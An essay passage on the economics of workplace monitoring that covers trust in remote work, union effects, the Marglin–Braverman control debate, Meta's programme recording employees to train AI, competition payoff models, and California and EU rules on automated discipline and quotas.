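Many managers doubt that people work properly at home. Sharon Parker, Caroline Knight and Anita Keller surveyed 215 managers and supervisors early in the pandemic for *Remote Managers Are Having Trust Issues* (2020), and 38% agreed that remote workers usually perform worse than those in an office. In a Microsoft survey two years later, 85% of business leaders said hybrid work made it hard to be confident that employees were productive, while 87% of employees said they were productive. Both results may be biased, because Microsoft sells software that it markets as helping with this problem, and the employees were judging themselves.

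An experiment at Trip.com, a Chinese travel company, suggests that such doubts can be wrong. Nicholas Bloom, Ruobing Han and James Liang reported in 2024 that the company randomly chose which of 1,612 employees could work from home two days a week. The performance of those who could did not suffer, and their resignations fell by a third. Managers had predicted on average that hybrid work would lower productivity by 2.6%, but afterwards they thought it had raised productivity by 1%.

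Firms may monitor people at home to replace lost information as well as out of distrust. A manager who shares an office with her team can see who is struggling, but she loses that information when they work from home. By Holmström's reasoning, a log of their activity then becomes more valuable, even if she trusts them completely. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) cites a report that digital monitoring doubled after the pandemic's shift to remote work, which fits both explanations. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to see what firms do with the software when remote workers turn out to perform as well as before. A manager who wanted information might keep the shared task list and drop the screenshots, while one who distrusted her staff would probably keep both.

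### Unions and works councils

Monitoring can be more common where workers have more power to resist it. EPRS reports that algorithmic management affects 70% of workers in Denmark, one of Europe's most unionised countries, compared with 27% in Greece. In the Equitable Growth survey, American union members also reported more monitoring than other workers. This suggests that firms don't use monitoring mainly to dominate their workers, since it might then be rarest where workers can resist.

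Similarly, Burdin and colleagues found more digital monitoring in European workplaces with employee representation. In Austria, Germany and the Netherlands, employers need approval from a works council, an elected body of employees, before they introduce monitoring technology. Burdin and colleagues argue that representatives reduce resentment by limiting punishment. Even with those limits, the employer can use the data to find bottlenecks or decide who needs training.

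A less charitable possibility is that employers want more information about organised workers because they are organised. The study doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't show what employers do with the data. Records of how employers use it would help, such as whether it leads mostly to training or to warnings.

At least one company has monitored for signs of union activity. Business Insider reported in 2020 that Whole Foods, Amazon's grocery chain, scored each of its stores on the risk that staff would unionise, using more than two dozen measures, including turnover and employee loyalty. This is direct evidence of motive, which most of the research lacks, but because the tool was built to assess union risk, it doesn't show that the chain tracks its cashiers' speed in order to fight unions.

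### The argument that bosses choose technology for control

People suspected employers of wanting control more than efficiency long before monitoring software existed. In *What Do Bosses Do?* (1974), the economist Stephen Marglin argued that better machines can't explain why English cloth-making moved from cottages into factories, because many early factories used much the same tools as the cottages. Cottage weavers decided when to work and how hard, and some kept some of the merchant's yarn for themselves. In a factory, the owner set the hours and watched the workers. Output per worker rose because people worked longer and more steadily, so a factory could be more profitable without producing more for the same effort.

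Marglin made a similar argument about the division of labour. Adam Smith had observed that pin-makers lose time when they switch between tasks. Marglin replied that one person could save the same time by drawing wire for several days and then cutting it for several more. In his account, owners gave each worker a single step so that no worker would know how to make a whole pin and be able to do without the owner.

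Harry Braverman, a former metalworker, extended this to modern management in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). His model was Frederick Taylor, the engineer who timed workers with a stopwatch. Under Taylor's system, managers first collect what skilled workers know, then plan the work themselves and give workers detailed instructions. The firm can then hire less skilled people at lower pay and replace any of them easily. On this view, a firm that watches skilled workers mainly gains their knowledge of how to do the work.

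The best efficiency reply comes from Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz, who in 1972 gave the example of two men loading heavy crates onto a truck. Nobody can tell from the number of crates loaded how much each man lifted, so each is tempted to let the other do more, and both end up poorer. They would do better to appoint someone to watch them and let her keep whatever remains after paying their wages, which gives her a reason to watch carefully. Workers might therefore choose a boss even if no boss had any power over them. In a direct reply to Marglin in 1986, the historian David Landes added that factories succeeded because powered machinery let them make goods more cheaply.

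Both sides expect monitoring to be profitable but disagree about where the profit comes from, so showing that it is profitable doesn't settle the argument. If two loaders were shirking and a supervisor stops it, the truck fills sooner and all three can gain. But if the loaders already worked at a reasonable pace and the owner uses a scanner to push them to exhaustion, the owner may gain only what they lose. The Nairobi minibus owners' profits seem to have come from both sources.

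In Marglin's argument, bosses want control because it makes them money, so they needn't enjoy power. Wanting control for its own sake is a separate motive, and to show it we need a case where someone knowingly gives up money to keep control. People do this in the laboratory, where Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz found in 2014 that volunteers typically demanded extra payment before they would let someone else make a decision for them. Executives may be similar, but the business cases are less clear. For instance, Gap's unstable schedules cost it sales, but head office apparently didn't know.

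### Recording people to train AI

In April 2026, Meta told American employees that it was installing software to capture their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, along with occasional images of their screens. According to memos seen by Reuters, the Model Capability Initiative was meant to train AI models, which still struggled with ordinary actions such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. This purpose resembles Braverman's account of managers gathering workers' knowledge of how to do their jobs.

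A Meta spokesman said the company would use the data only to train models, not to assess anyone's performance. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that contractors who label data for the company already worked under similar surveillance.

A firm that records employees to train an AI model needs them to work as they normally would, whereas a warehouse scanner is worth its cost only if it changes how packers work. The firm may accept lower output for a while in order to get the model. In a hypothetical firm, 1,000 employees each produce $100,000 a year, and recording them for one year lowers their output by 2%, which costs $2 million. If the resulting model then saves work worth $1 million a year, it covers that loss in two years, excluding computing costs. The programme would still look like a failure in an experiment that measured only the employees' own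 output.

Employees had reason to suspect that the model would replace them. Meta was about to lay off 10% of its workforce, and its chief technology officer had just described a future in which "our agents primarily do the work" while people direct and review them. More than 1,800 employees signed a petition to scrap the programme, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data* (2026). They also feared that it would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. At first nobody could opt out, but in June Meta let people pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time.

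The worry about sensitive data proved justified. *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (Stan, 2026) reported that Meta halted the programme later that month, after an engineer discovered that people across the company could open the collected data, which included private conversations. The programme was still suspended two months later, and Meta said that taking part would be optional if it returned. The company has not said whether it trained a model on the recordings, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were useful.

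Workers can resist visibly by petitioning, but they can also stop writing things down. Cullen and colleagues tested this in early 2025 with 1,039 full-time American workers from the online survey platform Prolific. Everyone watched a two-minute video about what AI can do at work. For a randomly chosen group, the video also explained that AI can learn these skills from recordings of employees.

Participants who heard about the recordings were less willing to document their work, demonstrate it on camera or accept more monitoring. An index of this reluctance, which also covered sharing work-related messages and AI prompts from personal accounts, was 35% higher than in the other group. A second index, which covered working more slowly, doing worse work and avoiding monitored systems, was 19% higher, but chance could explain that difference. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that workers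 would share less of what they know, but only weak evidence that they would evade monitoring.

People can say they would refuse without giving anything up, so a later version of the study put money at stake. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* reports that 971 participants could earn a $10 bonus by letting the researchers use their past survey answers. Of those who had learned that AI trains on such data, 41% refused, compared with 25% of the rest. This result is more convincing, although people who earn money from surveys have a particular reason to fear an AI that can fill them out. A salaried accountant may care less, or may not dare to refuse her employer.

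The model in *Labor as Capital* shows why holding back can be rational. Suppose a worker produces 100 a year and her pay is half of what the firm would lose without her, or 50 (the figures are invented). If she works openly for a year, the firm's AI learns to produce 60 without her. In the second year the firm would lose only 40 by letting her go, so her pay falls to 20. She still produces 100, but 30 of it now goes to the firm instead of her.

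If the employee keeps half of her knowledge to herself in the first year, the AI learns to produce only 30, and her pay in the second year is 35. Hiding it gains her 15, minus the effort it takes. But it also halves her first-year output in this model, so she produces 150 over the two years instead of 200. The firm would have had more output if it had never recorded her. The model probably overstates the damage, because a real employee can often do her job as well as ever without leaving notes. With a more capable AI, the gains could also outweigh the loss.

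Cullen and colleagues asked the workers who had learned about the recordings what they would prefer. About 70% liked the idea of owning their data and deciding whether to sell it, more than favoured a ban or collective ownership. In the model, individual ownership removes the reason to hide knowledge but may not protect pay, because one worker's data can substitute for another's. Bargaining as a group avoids this problem if its members can agree. The same problem would arise if Meta brought back its programme as an option. An employee who refused would keep her passwords out of the recordings, but a colleague's clicks on the same dropdown menu would train the AI just as well.

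## Whether competition pushes firms to adopt monitoring

The fourth premise of the case for monitoring is that once one firm adopts it, competition makes the others follow. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by measuring whether adopters take business from firms that don't monitor. A simple model suggests that competition can spread monitoring just as fast when it only lowers wages as when it raises output. Evidence on badly managed firms suggests that useless monitoring can also survive for years.

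### Two warehouses and three kinds of monitoring

Suppose warehouses A and B compete for the same orders, and each makes a profit of $10,000 a week when neither monitors. The tables show invented figures in thousands of dollars a week. If only B monitors, the two firms' profits are the reverse of what they are when only A monitors.

In the first case, monitoring raises net output. It saves each adopter $4,000 a week after paying for the software, and it doesn't hurt the workers. If only A adopts it, A passes half the saving on to customers through lower prices and wins orders away from B worth $3,000 in profit.

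| Monitoring raises net output | A's profit | B's profit | Workers | Customers | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither monitors | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A monitors | 15 | 7 | 0 | +2 | +4 |
| Both monitor | 11 | 11 | 0 | +6 | +8 |

Monitoring raises firm A's earnings from 10 to 15 if firm B doesn't monitor, and from 7 to 11 if B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both firms adopt monitoring. Customers get most of the benefit.

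In the second case, output stays the same, but monitoring lets each firm cut its wage bill by $5,000, as in the efficiency-wage example. The software costs $1,000.

| Monitoring only lowers wages | A's profit | B's profit | Workers | Customers | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither monitors | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A monitors | 15 | 7 | −5 | +2 | −1 |
| Both monitor | 11 | 11 | −10 | +6 | −2 |

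The profits are the same as in the first table, so firms face the same pressure to adopt monitoring. Even if the whole saving went to customers and each firm's profit returned to 10, a firm that stopped monitoring while its rival continued would see its profit fall to 7. Evidence that monitoring firms outcompete their rivals would therefore support premise 4 without showing that monitoring raises output.

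In the third case, monitoring changes neither output nor wages. It costs each adopter $2,000 a week, half for software and half for replacing staff who leave. A firm that adopts it alone also loses orders worth $1,000 to its rival.

| Monitoring achieves nothing | A's profit | B's profit | Workers | Customers | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither monitors | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A monitors | 7 | 11 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
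| Both monitor | 9 | 9 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

Now each firm earns more without monitoring, whatever the other does. But if both already monitor, they earn the same profit, so A's owner couldn't learn from either firm's accounts that she could gain $2,000 a week by stopping.

### How long badly managed firms survive

Competition removes costly mistakes only if firms notice them or go out of business because of them, and both can take a long time. In a 2011 review, the economist Chad Syverson reported that within narrowly defined American manufacturing industries, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity made almost twice as much as one at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. Some of this gap must come from errors in the data or differences between products. But the gaps tend to persist from year to year, which they wouldn't if inefficient plants quickly improved or closed.

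In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues arranged free advice from consultants for randomly chosen plants of large textile firms near Mumbai. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year. The firms had stayed in business without this gain, partly because tariffs protected them from imports. Some owners had never heard of the management practices the consultants recommended, and others doubted that they would be profitable.

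Many of those practices involved keeping better records of defects, breakdowns and stock, so the experiment also shows that measurement can raise output. For premise 4, though, it suggests that an industry can go without a profitable practice for a long time, and an unprofitable practice may last just as long.

Competition also favors profitable firms, which aren't always the most efficient ones. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson found in 2008 that demand for a plant's products affected its survival more than its efficiency did. A warehouse with loyal customers could therefore stay in business for years even if its scanners weren't worth their cost.

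Buying monitoring software that achieves nothing is usually a much smaller mistake than the ones in the Indian plants. Suppose a firm's labour costs are 30% of its revenue and its profit is 5%. If the software costs 0.2% of labour costs, it reduces profit by about 1.2%. Ordinary changes in sales would easily hide that loss, and few firms would fail because of it. A system that drives away experienced staff costs far more, so a firm that keeps it runs a greater risk of failing.

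Differences between countries also suggest that the pressure to adopt is limited. The OECD found algorithmic management tools in far fewer Japanese firms than American ones. Many of these firms sell only at home, so the Japanese ones don't compete with the American ones. Still, if the tools gave adopters a decisive advantage, more firms in a rich exporting country like Japan would probably use them.

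### When workers can leave

Workers can make monitoring unprofitable by leaving, as some of the electric car maker's recruits did, or by demanding more pay to accept it. But these responses depend on what other employers do.

In the second table's example, if A's workers can easily move to B and only A monitors, A spends $6,000 a week replacing the people who leave. This cuts its weekly profit from $15,000 to $9,000, so it does better not to monitor. If both firms monitor, workers have nowhere better to go. Each firm then earns $11,000, and one that stopped monitoring would earn $7,000, unless easier recruiting saved it a lot of money.

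The same industry could therefore settle with no monitoring or with monitoring everywhere. If an event made many firms adopt monitoring at once, the industry could shift from the first state to the second, and workers could no longer escape monitoring by quitting. The sudden spread of remote work in 2020 may have been such an event, since monitoring reportedly doubled, but nobody has shown that it left workers without unmonitored jobs to move to.

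Skilled staff usually have the most job alternatives. Some related evidence comes from firms that ordered people back to the office, which also reduces autonomy. *Return to Office Mandates and Brain Drain* (2024), by Yuye Ding, Mark Ma and colleagues, found that turnover rose after such orders, especially among senior and skilled employees. Commuting could explain this without any dislike of supervision, so it is only weak evidence about monitoring. If skilled workers do react to monitoring in the same way, a firm would have reason to monitor its packers but not its engineers.

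A rival can also compete by offering better jobs. The retailer Costco pays more than most of its competitors, and Wayne Cascio reported in 2006 that it lost 17% of its staff a year, compared with 44% at Walmart. Both companies have prospered for decades, so competition evidently doesn't force every retailer to treat its staff alike. Emanuel and Harrington studied warehouse raises at a company that got more output from higher pay without systematically tracking each worker. Neither example shows what would have happened if the firm had added monitoring.

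Leaving a job is much harder where few employers are hiring. José Azar, Ioana Marinescu and colleagues examined American online job vacancies from 2016, treating each occupation in each commuting area as a separate market. By the standard that competition authorities then used, 60% of these markets were highly concentrated. But they were mostly small and held only 16% of employment, so most American workers could choose among a fair number of employers. The threat of quitting should therefore have some influence on employers in cities, and much less in a town where one warehouse does most of the hiring.

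### Costs that fall on other people

Monitoring can be profitable for a firm and still reduce net output if others pay part of the cost. OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, estimated in 2015 that employers' compensation insurance covered only about 21% of the medical costs and lost wages from work injuries. Workers, their families and their private health insurance paid about 63%, and taxpayers paid the rest.

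In the invented packing example, the scanners raised net output by only half a parcel an hour after all costs. If the warehouse pays 21% of the injury costs, its own gain is about 1.3 parcels an hour. A rival that refuses to speed up its packers gives up that larger gain.

Class Law Group's *California Warehouse Quota Law (AB 701)* quotes a California Senate committee's suggestion that Amazon may have made a "market-based decision" that avoiding injuries would cost it more than keeping its delivery speeds. The committee was speculating about Amazon's motive, but a firm that bears only a fifth of the cost of injuries could make the same decision without ill will, and its competitors would face the same calculation.

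The public also loses money when platforms wrongly treat employees as self-employed. In *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026), Simet and Bacciarelli cite a European Commission estimate that up to €4 billion a year in taxes and social insurance contributions goes uncollected. A platform that avoids these contributions can undercut a taxi company that pays them, even if the taxi company is better at matching drivers with passengers.

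Firms sometimes adopt monitoring because a large customer requires it. Small companies that deliver for Amazon can hardly refuse its cameras. Medicaid, the American public health programme for people on low incomes, has a similar influence over home care. A 2016 federal law requires electronic records of where and when Medicaid-funded carers start and finish their visits, mainly to prevent fraud. An agency that refuses loses its Medicaid business, so its adoption of tracking doesn't show whether tracking makes carers more productive.

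Falling prices also help monitoring spread. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) cites estimates that employers can choose from more than 550 "bossware" products. When monitoring comes free with other software, a firm needs only a slight hope of benefit to switch it on. The firm also has little reason to switch it off if it proves useless, since it costs nothing and so doesn't put the firm at a disadvantage.

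### California's rules on automated discipline

A law can change these payoffs by making monitoring more expensive or by removing one source of its profit. In both of the first two tables, a charge on all monitoring would have to exceed $5,000 a week to stop the first firm from adopting, and it would then block the useful system along with the harmful one. A minimum wage that prevented any wage cut would better target the harmful system, because monitoring would then only cost the firm money in the second case, while the saving in the first case would remain.

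California has instead regulated what employers do with the data. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies primarily on one, a human must corroborate the decision. The employer must also notify the employee in writing and, if she asks, describe the data about her that the system used.

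Suppose warehouse A makes ten such decisions a week, and a manager who costs $50 an hour spends an hour reviewing each. The reviews cost $500 a week, far less than the $5,000 A gains by being the first to monitor, so the law would rarely stop a firm from tracking its workers. It could prevent some wrongful dismissals, which would also help the firm, because wrongful dismissals weaken the incentive to work hard.

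The check may be weak in practice. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) describes a June draft that required the reviewer to investigate independently. The final text lets the reviewer use the same data that produced the automated result. For example, if a scanner log doesn't show that a conveyor broke, a manager who checks only the log will confirm that the packer was slow.

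The penalty is $500 per violation. If skipping a review saves a firm $50, the penalty deters it only when it expects authorities to catch more than one violation in ten. Courts can add punitive damages and legal fees, so a lower chance of being caught may be enough. But employees can't sue under the law themselves, which leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

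The final version also covers only employees, while the June draft included independent contractors. California treats most app-based drivers as contractors, so the law probably won't protect a driver whom Uber's software deactivates.

Employers' groups opposed even the narrower bill, SB 947. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the California Chamber of Commerce objected to compliance costs and possible penalties. The Chamber had earlier put the cost of a broader bill, SB 7, at up to $1 billion (CalChamber, 2025). That would be about $55 for each of California's roughly 18 million employees. The estimate doesn't apply to SB 947, which dropped SB 7's requirement to notify workers before using a system.

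The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft and Workday, objects more specifically that SB 947 doesn't define when an employer "primarily relies" on a system. If software flags a packer as slow and her manager watches her for ten minutes before writing her up, it isn't clear whether the software or the manager made the decision. The employer has to prove its side in such a dispute, so a cautious firm may review and document every case. The alliance also notes that state privacy rules on automated decisions will apply from January 2027, and wants to see how those work first.

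The privacy rules cover only decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Critics had warned the privacy agency that this would leave a loophole for employers who follow the software but keep a person nominally in charge. SB 947 covers some of those employers, which is a good reason to have both sets of rules, although firms will spend more complying with two definitions than with one.

Supporters of SB 947, led by the California Federation of Labor Unions, reply that employers can still use the software and only have to check its decisions. They cite a survey in which 60% of managers used AI for decisions such as raises and dismissals, and a fifth of those let it decide without human input. That would be 12% of all managers, but the figure is only a rough guide because the survey was by ResumeBuilder, a CV-writing company.

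Newsom vetoed SB 7 in 2025, partly because it restricted the use of customer ratings, which he called a potentially valuable tool for rewarding good employees. SB 947 has no such restriction. The Chicago study of UberX drivers gives his objection some support, since passengers gave higher ratings for smoother driving.

Newsom signed AB 1883 on the same day. Early drafts would have restricted facial recognition and many other uses of surveillance, but the enacted text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) bans only AI surveillance tools that infer emotions or collect data from the nervous system. The law may affect call-centre software that judges whether an agent sounds irritated. Employers can probably still legally count how often an agent says "please", time her calls and track her keystrokes.

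California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) describes AB 1883 as "severely restraining" tools such as productivity monitoring, but the enacted text allows any use outside two restricted categories. Supporters of regulation consider the new laws a starting point. Lansing (2026), in *Are You Sure You’re Not Being Surveilled At Work?*, summarises a report in which Californian labour and research groups also call for workers to be able to appeal decisions, correct their data and enforce their rights themselves.

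### Limits on warehouse quotas

California's warehouse law, AB 701, comes closer to regulating the pace of work. Since January 2022, it has applied to employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state. They must give each worker a written description of any quota and the penalty for missing it. A quota is illegal if meeting it would prevent workers from taking breaks, using the toilet or following safety rules. A worker who believes a quota has prevented any of these can request the last 90 days of data on her work speed.

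AB 701 removes part of the profit from a fast pace without banning measurement. A firm can keep most of what it gains from scanners that help packers find the right box, but it and its Californian rivals must give up what they gain from packers skipping their breaks. A firm that would have preferred a slower pace therefore no longer loses orders to one that pushes harder.

That only works if the state enforces the law. The *AB 701 Legislative Report* from the California Labor Commissioner's Office covers the law's first year, when the office received 168 reports of violations. More than half alleged that quotas prevented compliance with safety standards. The office wrote to 1,105 warehouse employers to ask about their quotas, and only 361 replied. By late December 2022, investigators had visited 654 employers, but the office did not yet have data on quotas at warehouses with high injury rates.

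In 2024 the Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed, again arguing that it had no fixed quotas, so the law's reach may depend on whether ranking workers against each other counts as setting a quota.

According to SHRM, an association of human resources managers, opponents argued that safety law already banned such quotas and that AB 701 might drive warehouses out of California. The payoff tables support the second argument in principle, because a firm that can't monitor earns 7 while a rival outside the state earns 15. But a warehouse that promises next-day delivery in Los Angeles can't move far. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have since passed similar laws, which also reduces the advantage of moving.

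Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how AB 701 affected injuries or output. Researchers could reasonably test its effects by comparing single-warehouse firms just above the law's 100-worker threshold with those just below it, before and after 2022. If the law works, injuries should fall more in the larger firms, and the change in correct parcels per paid hour would show any loss of productivity. Some firms may have stayed below 100 workers to avoid the law, so the researchers would have to check for an unusual number of warehouses with 99 workers.

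### Platform work in Europe

The European Union's platform-work directive could change payoffs more than either Californian approach, because it affects who counts as an employee. Simet and Bacciarelli explain that if a platform controls someone's work, the law will presume she is its employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Platforms must also tell workers how automated systems judge them, and only a human may suspend or dismiss them.

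If drivers were employees, a platform might have to pay them for time spent waiting, depending on whether national law counts it as paid work. In the invented ride-hailing example, 25 extra drivers produced only ten extra trips an hour. If each trip costs the passenger €20 and the platform keeps a quarter, the extra drivers bring it €50 an hour. Paying each of them €12 an hour would cost the platform €300, while the extra trips would bring in only €200 even if it kept the full fares. The platform would then recruit fewer drivers and have more reason to shorten the gaps between trips.

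Platforms have long objected that drivers would lose the freedom to choose their hours if they became employees. Simet and Bacciarelli, who advocate for gig workers, reply that this flexibility often comes with very low pay. They cite a survey of about 1,000 delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux who earned less than €4 an hour after expenses. Both sides may be right, since some drivers would accept lower pay for flexible hours and others have no better option.

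The directive also requires platforms to consult workers' representatives before changing their systems. Consultation need not mean less monitoring, judging by the European workplaces that Burdin and colleagues studied.

All but four member states missed the 2 December 2026 deadline to write the directive into national law, according to Stawiska (2026), *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. The four were Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Unions fear that some of the other member states will use the new legislation to weaken existing protections.

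European privacy law already restricts fully automated decisions. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for deactivating drivers automatically without adequate human review. At California's rate of $500 per violation, Uber would need about 1.9 million violations to owe that much. A fine of that size could outweigh the savings from automation. But it concerns conduct between 2018 and 2022, and Uber is appealing. A rival that paid people to review every deactivation would therefore have borne the extra cost for years before the law made Uber pay anything.
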